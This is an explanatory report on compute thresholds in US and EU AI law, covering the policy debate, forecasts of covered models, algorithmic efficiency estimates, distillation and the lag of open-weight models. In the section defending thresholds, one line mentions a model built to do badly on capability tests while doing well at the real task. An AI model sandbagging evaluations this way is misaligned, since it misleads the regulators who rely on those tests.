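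The United States set the first legal line with the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), issued on 30 October. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Developers above either line had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The 10^26 figure matched earlier proposals to regulate models with more training compute than any already in use, though some of these had suggested 10^27. It was meant to cover the next generation of models, and by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above it.

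President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), but its 10^26 threshold outlasted it. California's legislature had already adopted the same threshold in a 2024 bill, which also required that a covered model cost at least $100 million to build, though the governor vetoed it. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected that curing cancer might take a model of that size, according to KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*. The people who drafted such rules conceded that the threshold was an imperfect starting point.

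European negotiators were meanwhile arguing over whether to regulate the developers of general-purpose models at all. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* calls this one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied topics of the talks. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) describes a compromise text from the first week of December 2023. The text automatically put every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in a "systemic" category and let a new AI Office add other models by criteria such as their number of business users. The negotiators reached political agreement on 8 December.

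Experts told Fortune (2023) that only GPT-4 would automatically meet the EU's compute threshold. The law professor Philipp Hacker thought Google's Gemini and one or two others might also meet it, and Hacker (2023) called the threshold too high because so few models would. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, meaning those that match or exceed the strongest so far. The EU AI Act's *Recital 111* calls compute only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and describes the threshold as an initial one. Compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data counts toward the threshold, as does pretraining compute.

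The American threshold was therefore meant for models beyond the 2023 frontier, and the European one for models already at it. Heim and Koessler draw this distinction and note that the higher American threshold is more likely to miss a dangerous model, while the lower European one is more likely to cover harmless ones.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler defended both laws in 2024, mainly on the grounds that compute is a practical measure and less because it tracks risk closely. Developers have to estimate how much compute they will use before training so they can reserve the chips, which lets regulators require protection against theft while training is still under way. Capability tests come too late for that, and developers can game them by choosing which tests to run or by building a model that does badly on the test but well at the real task.

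A compute threshold is hard to evade because, with a given method, using less compute produces a weaker model. A company that cuts its training run to 9 x 10^24 FLOP to stay under the European threshold therefore loses capability. Better algorithms do let a company achieve more with less compute, but Heim and Koessler class this as ordinary progress rather than evasion, and regulators can keep up with it by updating the threshold. That distinction matters less to someone worried about what the resulting model can do, since the developer's motive doesn't change the model's capabilities.

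They compare the threshold to screening rules in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site in depth only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Crossing such a line prompts a closer look but does not establish harm. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), carried out in late 2024, found that most of its 166 expert respondents favoured several types of threshold, each with its own purpose.

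Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators count only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning typically added about 1% to the total and the known scaling laws did not describe its effects. They thought later enhancements were unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others pretrained with far more compute. The jump from GPT-4o to o1-high soon made both that prediction and the recommendation look doubtful.

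### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published earlier in 2024, was the main critique of compute thresholds. It argues that neither government had justified the number it chose, and gives evidence that the link between compute and performance is shifting. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, clearly outperformed Falcon, an open model with 180 billion. Aya 23, also with 8 billion, beat the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily scores among those with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% in two years.

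Hooker attributes some capability gains to cleaner data, fine-tuning, distillation from stronger models and better architectures, most of which add few or no FLOP. Other gains come after training, when a model drafts several answers and keeps the best, or looks up documents. Hooker cites estimates that such methods can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. She adds that scaling laws have reliably predicted only loss, and have been erratic at predicting the abilities that concern regulators.

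Her test case was the American threshold for biological models, set at 10^23 operations. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM used six times that amount, and several others came within a factor of ten of the threshold, but none posed a clearly different risk from earlier models. A developer could also avoid this lower threshold by keeping biological data under half of the training set.

The comparisons between large and small models are weaker evidence than they seem, because they rank models by parameters while the laws count FLOP. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used the same training compute, so a small model that beats a large one may have used just as much compute. All the models in Hooker's examples also used less than 10^25 FLOP, so they cannot show that a model under the threshold matched one above it. The leaderboard trend supports her argument better because it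 shows capability rising quickly among models of fixed size, though some of that rise may come from longer training.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged the purpose of the thresholds. They argued that a first filter need only be roughly right, because closer study follows. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from Cohere, where Hooker then ran the research lab, argues that compute is a poor measure of risk. Heim and Koessler largely agree, but the two sides differ over whether a crude measure can still identify which models need closer study.

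Closer review can correct the filter when it catches a model by mistake, but not when it misses one, because nobody looks closely at the models it misses. The European law partly fixes this by letting the Commission designate a model below the line as a systemic risk. The American order applied only above its lines. Hooker preferred a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover the top 5 to 10% of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures.

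### The drift that the designers expected

Both governments knew that their thresholds would become outdated. The American order directed the Commerce Department to update its definition "as needed on a regular basis". The AI Act directs the Commission to amend its thresholds in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler suspect that the mention of hardware efficiency reflects a misunderstanding, because hardware efficiency affects only the price of a training run.

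The Act also doesn't settle whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but a category defined by "the most advanced" models rises with the frontier. If the threshold followed the frontier, a model that matched GPT-4 with less compute in 2026 would not be among the most advanced, so the threshold would not need to cover it. To include that model, the Commission would have to designate it individually.

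Lawmakers already had access to an estimate that implied faster change than the gradual weakening Heim and Koessler expected. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms for language models had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If GPT-4 took 2 x 10^25 FLOP, one doubling would reduce the compute needed for an equivalent model to the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4's release. Three doublings fit in that time, which would reduce the compute needed to about 2.5 x 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the threshold.

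Forecasters concentrated on the opposite problem, that too many models would cross the thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many would cross by the end of 2028. They started from the total computation available for AI. Past data suggested that it would grow by a factor of 6.3 a year, and a separate forecast suggested 3.4. They gave the forecast three times the weight of the past data, for a median of 4.1. They assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

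They then divided the training share among models of different sizes, based on the pattern among 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023. About 90% of each year's training compute in that pattern goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and about a tenth as much goes to the next tier down. The size of the largest run was the most uncertain input, so they varied it from 5% to 50% of the year's total. They ran the simulation 1,000 times.

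| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% interval) | Models above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

When Kumar and Manning published their forecast in April 2025, about 30 public models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations, and two with more than 10^26. The Biden administration had reused the 10^26 threshold in a rule on AI exports shortly before leaving office. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

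Their intervals contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but this is limited support for the method because they had fitted it to data that included those years. The totals could be too low because the database leaves out obscure models, though they could also overstate the regulator's workload, since some of the models will never go on sale in Europe.

Kumar and Manning's simulation counts training runs by size and has no variable for capability, so its totals would be the same whether algorithms stood still or improved tenfold a year. It forecasts many models above the threshold but doesn't estimate how many capable ones will fall below it. They suggest either giving regulators more staff and less risky models lighter duties, or excluding some models from the rules. If regulators excluded models by raising the threshold, they would have fewer to review, but more capable models would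 go unreported.

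## How quickly a given capability becomes cheaper to train

Estimates of g, the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year, have risen from about 3 to about 6. One estimate, for the cost of matching an existing model, is about 60. The later estimates don't invalidate the earlier ones, because they measure different things. Some researchers measured how well models predict text, and others measured how well finished models do on tests. Matching an existing model is also a different task from improving on the best available methods.

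### From loss to benchmark scores

The figure of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered more than 200 language model results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard text collections, WikiText and the Penn Treebank. They fitted scaling laws with an added term for improving methods, to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Larger training runs still contributed more to the improvement over those years than better algorithms did.

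These data end in 2023 and cover pretraining only. On this measure the jump from GPT-4o to o1-high would barely register.

Counting post-training means scoring finished models, and a single benchmark is a poor ruler over long periods because models go from failing it to nearly perfect scores within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They predicted each score as

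score = σ(α(M − D)),

where M is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty gets 50%. Because many models took several of the same tests, the fit can place models from 2023 and 2025 on one scale even if they share no benchmark. Epoch AI uses a rescaled version of this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score that it keeps up to date.

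To get from capability to efficiency, Ho and colleagues assumed that

M = k ln F + b,

where F is training compute. The slope k says how much capability extra compute buys when the methods stay the same, and b stands for the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed M falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

They estimated k from Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the only families with enough data on models of several sizes trained by the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the required compute fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297/0.168)). By this estimate, algorithms accounted for a little over half of the frontier's yearly gain of 0.55 units, and larger training runs for the rest.

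This result depends heavily on twelve Llama models. The value of k for Llama 2 gives a 4-fold yearly fall, and the value for Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold fall. With statistical error, the range runs from no fall to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 value but found no strong reason to drop it. Their central estimate rose to about 9-fold when they tracked the models with the most efficient methods at each date instead of the most capable models. Some very capable models score well because they used a great deal of compute, so tracking the most capable models understates how good the best methods are.

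### Catching up with an existing model

An analysis of models released between 2023 and 2025 estimated how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell, without using scaling laws. It used compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks. At every fifth point on the index, the author listed the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to see how fast the minimum fell. The average rate across levels, with weights the author chose by judgement, was 57-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold.

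The fitted rate was 2-fold a year at one level and nearly 30,000-fold at another, because some of the lines span only a few weeks or months. After considering other evidence, the author settled on about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. In an appendix to the *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues had tried much the same method and found rates from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10, but they judged the method less reliable than their main one.

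Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba give the estimate some support. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and beat it on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold a year. However, the newer model writes out long reasoning before it answers. It costs about as much per token but uses many more tokens, so each answer costs more than the older model's, and the extra inference compute offsets some of the saving in training compute.

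One critic objected that the 60-fold figure depended on Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many researchers think the developers of both models used a huge amount of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which makes the models easy to match with less compute. The author reran the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44-fold and an unchanged median of 16-fold. The critic then withdrew the claim that those two models drove the result, but pointed out that a method this sensitive to one or two models cannot give a precise answer. Their forecasts ended up fairly close. For a capability level that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had reached in September 2025, the author forecast a 20-fold fall in the compute needed over the following year, and the critic forecast about 13-fold.

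The critic's underlying point still holds after the rerun, because it concerns what the number means. Frontier efficiency is how much more capability the best methods get from a given amount of compute. To measure it, researchers have to estimate what last year's methods would have achieved in a much larger run that nobody carried out. Catch-up is the least compute anyone has used to match an existing capability, and measuring it requires only release dates, scores and compute totals. Catch-up can go faster because a follower knows that the goal is reachable, may have read how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs.

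Measured catch-up may also overstate algorithmic progress if the first developer to reach a capability trained its model inefficiently. Suppose the best methods need 10^25 FLOP for some capability, but the first developer to release a model with it uses 4 x 10^25. A year later the best methods have improved threefold, and another developer matches the model with 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP. The measured catch-up is twelvefold, though algorithms improved only threefold. This kind of error is more likely because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely disclose training compute, so efficient early models can be left out of the data. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but it was missing from the comparison, so the trend line for that level started too high and fell too steeply.

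Catch-up is the more relevant rate for a compute threshold, because a regulator wants to know when anyone could, by any means, reach the capability with less compute than the threshold. But the rate is only meaningful alongside the compute the first model actually used. Applying the 60-fold figure to an efficiently trained model would greatly overestimate how fast the required compute falls.

A tenfold fall takes ln(10) / ln(g) years, by the formula from the first section. The American threshold is ten times the European one, so the third column below also shows how long a capability takes to drop from the first to the second.

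| Yearly fall in required compute | What the estimate measures | Time for a tenfold fall | FLOP needed after two years, starting from 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Pretraining loss, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 years | 1.1 x 10^25 |
| 6x | Benchmark scores of frontier models | 1.3 years | 2.8 x 10^24 |
| 16x | Catching up, median | 10 months | 3.9 x 10^23 |
| 60x | Catching up, weighted average | 7 months | 2.8 x 10^22 |

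The rate in the bottom row is hard to believe over two full years, because a developer could then match a 10^26 FLOP model with roughly the compute at which early versions of GPT-3 first managed arithmetic. Even at a 6-fold reduction per year, the compute needed to match that model would fall below the European threshold after two years, so the dispute over the higher rates matters less for the existing laws than the size of the disagreement suggests.

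### DeepSeek-V3 below both lines

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, five months after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) compares the two models' final training runs. DeepSeek used 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a restricted version of the H100, while Meta used about 30.84 million GPU-hours on the H100.

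GPU-hours convert to FLOP through the chip's speed and the share of that speed that a real run achieves, known as utilisation. With a peak of 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilisation, typical round numbers for such chips, the sum for DeepSeek-V3 is

2.788 x 10^6 hours x 3,600 seconds x 10^15 x 0.4 = about 4 x 10^24 FLOP.

That is two-fifths of the European threshold and a twenty-fifth of the American one. Under the same assumptions, Llama 3.1 405B used about 4.4 x 10^25 FLOP, over four times the European threshold. DeepSeek did part of its arithmetic at lower precision, which lets a chip perform more operations a second, so the real total could be higher. But to reach 10^25 FLOP, the chips would have had to average 10^15 operations a second each for the whole run. Epoch AI estimates 3.8 x 10^24 FLOP for the later DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which is close to the figure here.

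The GPU-hours cover only the final training run, so they approximate the legal total fairly well but are a poor guide to what a newcomer would have to spend.

An elevenfold drop in five months works out at about 300-fold a year, much faster than algorithmic progress. Much of the gap reflects how Meta chose to train. Llama 3.1 405B runs its whole network on every token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides part of its network into many specialised blocks and runs only a few of them for each token, so each token uses a small fraction of its 671 billion parameters.

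Josephson attributes the model's strength to this design, mixed-precision arithmetic and a form of attention that needs less memory. He argues that the most valuable of these changes work best in large runs. He concludes that restricting chips slows the discovery of such methods, but that models trained below any fixed FLOP level can still become more capable, which makes a regulatory threshold harder to define.

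### Algorithms that gain more at scale

A better method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss. If the old method needs 10^20 FLOP and the new one needs 5 x 10^19, the gain is 2. An algorithm is scale-dependent if its gain changes with the size of the training run, which a single value of g does not capture.

The biggest known case is the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, whereas a transformer compares all the tokens in a passage directly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating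 to the larger runs of 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, gives a compute reduction of about 77 times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quotes slightly different values from the same work, about 6, 28 and 91, which also increase with scale.

The gain keeps growing because the two designs follow power laws with different exponents. Suppose the transformer's loss, excluding the part that no model could remove, falls as C^(−p) and the LSTM's as C^(−q), with p larger than q. To match a transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM then needs compute proportional to C^(p/q), so the ratio between them grows in proportion to C^(p/q − 1).

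Gundlach and colleagues used this to explain the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study had found between 2012 and 2023. They removed later improvements from a small transformer one at a time and found that most were worth less than a factor of 2. All the changes together, including the move away from the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7-fold. They then extrapolated to a typical large run of 2023, about 1.3 x 10^22 FLOP. At that scale, they estimated that the move to the transformer was worth 352-fold and that the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and text added 3.7-fold. With smaller changes, the total came to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP, they estimated only about 20-fold progress over the whole period, less than the 32-fold they credit to better chips over ten years.

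A company at the frontier therefore gains more from such methods than a small developer does, and small experiments can mislead. Multi-query attention, a way of saving memory, looked unimpressive on small models in 2019 but became important once models outgrew the memory of their chips. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up AI research, doubts that this protects the leaders much, because researchers can extrapolate from modest experiments. Josephson answers that a small experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, more than most outsiders can use.

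Other evidence suggests that some gains shrink with scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired a public model recipe with a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored the results on a set of fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. They suspect that careful data selection matters less for very large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text, and that model research mattered mainly because it made huge runs possible.

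Multiplying Patel and Han's two gains gives 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Forethought reports nearly the same pace for a fixed budget of 10^18 FLOP, a 155-fold gain from 2017 to 2025. Its figure is 21,400-fold when the budget grows with the actual frontier. The two small-scale estimates agree partly by luck, because Forethought's includes the switch from the LSTM and Patel and Han's starts after it. Still, both are well below 3-fold a year.

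Scale-dependent gains are greatest in large training runs, so the compute needed for a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP can fall quickly even while small developers working at 10^20 FLOP see little change. The American and European thresholds are both in the range where these gains are greatest. Mixture-of-experts designs may be one source of such gains. Gundlach and colleagues count them as a constant 2-fold gain, but Forethought cites two papers that found 7-fold and 20-fold gains, growing with compute.

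Forethought concludes that a hard cap on the size of training runs would hold back capability better than a steady threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability implies, since the next large gains might appear only in runs that the cap forbids. Current laws impose duties on runs above their compute thresholds but don't forbid them, so developers can find a method in a run of 10^27 FLOP and then use it in one of 10^25.

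Gundlach and colleagues' experiments stop many orders of magnitude short of those sizes, so the larger figures depend on the fitted exponents continuing to hold up to them. Their study also covers methods only up to 2023. Nobody has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning varies with scale. Forethought thinks it probably rises, because training can only strengthen successes that a model already sometimes achieves.

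### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, and of one unreleased model. Laboratories normally keep these figures secret. Pachocki, who released them, wants developers to use loss in setting common safety limits. OpenAI measured every model on the same text, taken from its own codebase and kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a more recent model that began producing major results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

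In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the points. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 takes less than a year instead of nearly seven.

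OpenAI plotted loss against dates, and loss falls both when a developer uses more compute and when its methods improve, so the sevenfold figure does not measure algorithmic efficiency alone. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would separate the two effects.

The size of the gain is also uncertain because it depends on the scaling law's exponent for this text. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 corresponds to about 37 times more effective compute. With an exponent of 0.1, it corresponds to about 6 times more.

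The break may have an ordinary explanation in OpenAI's history. According to the LessWrong user gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*), the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 with a model called Spud. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research arriving together. If so, the steep line reflects OpenAI clearing a backlog of methods and unused compute, and the rate should fall once the backlog is gone. The flat stretch before it would then understate how fast methods were improving, since OpenAI had not yet used them in a large run. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to have proved it.

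The shape of the curve may partly come from how it was measured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a worry that the numbers are not corrected for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict individually, so such a change could hide real progress in the middle of the curve. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text to measure with. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the pattern. Anthropic's loss also falls over time on the curve Kaplan published in reply.

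The curve is more informative about the years when it barely moved, because models kept improving. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was far stronger but had nearly the same pretraining loss. OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the starkest example, in which GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149.

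Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates this hidden progress for models whose weights anyone can download. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, ECI scores rose about 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to closed models. If it does, the 3-fold estimate leaves out a large part of what makes a given capability cheaper to reach, because it is based only on pretraining loss.

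## How strong capabilities reach small and cheap models

Generating a token takes about two FLOP for each parameter the model uses, and training on a token takes about six. A model with a tenth of the parameters therefore needs about a tenth of the compute per token to run. It also needs about a tenth of the memory, which determines whether it fits on a single chip. Developers have several ways to bring such a model close to the ability of a much larger one. These methods save different mixes of training compute, inference compute and memory, and one of them uses more training compute than the standard method.

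### Learning from a stronger model

The classic form of distillation trains a small model (the student) on the output probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). Ordinary text shows a model only the token that came next, such as "Paris" after "The capital of France is". A teacher gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which also tells the student that "Lyon" is a more sensible mistake than "seven". Training then adjusts the student to reduce

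loss = sum over all tokens x of P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where P(x) is the teacher's probability for token x and Q(x) is the student's. The loss is zero when the two agree. Each token teaches the student more, so it needs fewer of them. Few companies give outsiders the full list of probabilities, so developers mostly use this form on their own models.

Distillation from answers requires only the teacher's text. A developer puts many questions to the teacher, keeps the good replies and continues training the student on them. Anyone who can buy access to the teacher can do this, including its owner's foreign rivals. But a student learns little about how to solve other hard problems from final answers alone. Reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a reasoning model writes before it answers, show the method.

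In January 2025, DeepSeek showed how much training on traces can improve a model. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on traces from its own reasoning model, R1. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model of that size scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, and DeepSeek's version scored 62%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 60% three months earlier. In May 2025, DeepSeek did the same with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which scored 61%. Meta's Llama 3.1 model of that size had scored 26% ten months earlier.

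The extra training takes little compute. Suppose the teacher generates a million traces of 10,000 tokens each. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on them takes 6 x (3.2 x 10^10) x 10^10, or about 2 x 10^21 FLOP, a five-thousandth of the European threshold. If the teacher uses 100 billion parameters per token, generating the traces takes another 2 x 10^21 FLOP. Distillation therefore saves most of the training compute otherwise needed for the same ability, provided someone has already trained the teacher. The student also needs less compute and memory to run because it is small.

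Synthetic data extends the idea to pretraining. A strong model writes textbook passages, exercises or programs, and the developer checks them, for example by running the programs, and discards those that fail. The student learns more from each token than from ordinary web text, which saves training compute. Inference gets cheaper only because a small model becomes good enough to use in place of a larger one. Microsoft's Phi models rely heavily on synthetic data. Phi-4, with about 15 billion parameters, scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, against 49% for GPT-4o seven months earlier.

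A developer can also improve a small model by reinforcement learning, without a teacher model. Much of the cost comes from generating the model's many attempts at each problem, so starting with a small model keeps training cheaper. Alibaba used this method on a 32-billion-parameter base model to make QwQ-32B, released in March 2025. QwQ-32B scored 59% on GPQA Diamond, 12 points above Qwen2.5, and 48 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 26 for Qwen2.5.

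Reinforcement learning takes less training compute than pretraining a larger model to the same score, and it doesn't increase the memory needed for the weights. It usually raises inference compute, because the answers get longer. A small base model also limits the result, because it finds fewer solutions for training to reinforce. A teacher model's traces contain solutions the small model would not have found alone, so distillation and reinforcement learning work well together.

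### Cutting the cost of each answer

The Chinchilla rule finds the best model for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model. A developer who expects many users can train a smaller model on far more text than the rule recommends. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters needs 2 trillion tokens to reach a certain loss, and one with 50 billion needs 6 trillion. Training takes 1.2 x 10^24 FLOP for the larger model and 1.8 x 10^24 for the smaller. But the smaller model uses 10^11 fewer FLOP for every token it generates, so its total compute is lower after 6 trillion tokens, a volume that a popular service soon reaches.

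The venture capital firm a16z calls this longer training a major reason small models have improved. The extra training compute reduces the compute and memory needed for inference. In the example, the model that is cheaper to run counts 50% more towards a legal threshold.

Mixture-of-experts models save compute in both training and use, but they don't save memory, because the chip has to hold every specialised block in memory even though each token uses only a few. Alibaba released three comparable Qwen3 models on the same day in April 2025. The mixture-of-experts version, which has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token, scored 62% on GPQA Diamond. Conventional models scored 60% with about 15 billion parameters and 67% with about 33 billion. The mixture-of-experts model therefore roughly matched the smaller conventional model, which does several times more arithmetic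 per token, but it needed about twice as much memory. DeepSeek-V3 combined this design with a training method in which the model predicts several tokens at once, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025).

Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits. Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits per parameter, and users can compress them to about four bits with some loss of quality. This saves memory and speeds up each answer, because the chip has less data to move, but it doesn't reduce training compute. a16z doubts that quantisation can keep lowering costs at the pace of other methods.

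Epoch AI calculated how large a model one gaming card can run. The card must hold the compressed weights (about 0.54 bytes per parameter), the key-value cache (intermediate results for the text so far), and some overhead. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes (22.4 gibibytes) of memory. With 6.6 gibibytes for the cache and 2 for overhead, it has room for about 27 billion parameters. With 16-bit weights, it would hold only about 7 billion. The newer RTX 5090, with 32 gigabytes, holds about 40 billion compressed parameters.

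Those limits assume a text of about 8,000 tokens. Some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens on average, and Epoch AI estimates that the cache would then take 15 gibibytes. By the same calculation, the RTX 5090 would have room for only about 25 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a small model both more capable and harder to run on a small machine.

### How far small and open models trail the frontier

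Epoch AI used these memory limits to measure how far models that run on one gaming card lag behind the frontier. At each date, it took the best open-weight model that would fit on Nvidia's top gaming card, which meant up to 28 billion parameters when that was the RTX 4090 and up to 40 billion when it was the RTX 5090. It fitted one straight line to those models' scores over time and another to the frontier models' scores, then averaged the distance between the lines. The data ran to August 2025, when an RTX 5090 cost under $2,500.

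The lag was 6 to 12 months, depending on the test. For example, OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 75% on GPQA Diamond and 84% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. In July 2025 the Korean company LG released EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model that anyone could download, which scored 74% and 82% on the same tests.

| Models compared with the frontier | Measure | Date of data | Lag in months |
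|---|---|---|---|
| Single-GPU | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | to August 2025 | 6.3 |
| Single-GPU | MMLU-Pro | to August 2025 | 7.3 |
| Single-GPU | GPQA Diamond | to August 2025 | 7.4 |
| Single-GPU | LM Arena (users' votes) | to August 2025 | 12.4 |
| Open-weight, any size | Epoch Capabilities Index | October 2025 | 3 |
| Open-weight, any size | Epoch Capabilities Index | from January 2026 | 4 |
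| Open-weight, any size | Hacking and cyber defence | August 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Open-weight, any size | Furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | about 7 |
| Open-weight, any size | Cyber version of the ECI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

Epoch AI earlier estimated that open-weight models of any size were 5 to 22 months behind the frontier. The best of these models must score at least as high as the best single-GPU model on the same test and date, so the wider range reflects older data and different tests. By October 2025, Epoch AI put the lag at three months on its combined index. For the period since January 2026, it found a lag of four months and a score gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

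The lag is longer for some abilities that concern regulators. The UK's AI Security Institute found the best open models four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and compares GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models.

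The single-GPU result is better evidence about thresholds than a short lag for open-weight models of any size, because some of those models are very large. A conventional model with 40 billion parameters, the most an RTX 5090 can hold, would have to train on about 42 trillion tokens to use 10^25 FLOP, 30 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, but a developer would need an unusual amount of it to reach the European threshold, let alone the American one. Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 12 months is therefore a rough upper limit on how long a frontier benchmark score took to appear in a model below both laws' thresholds.

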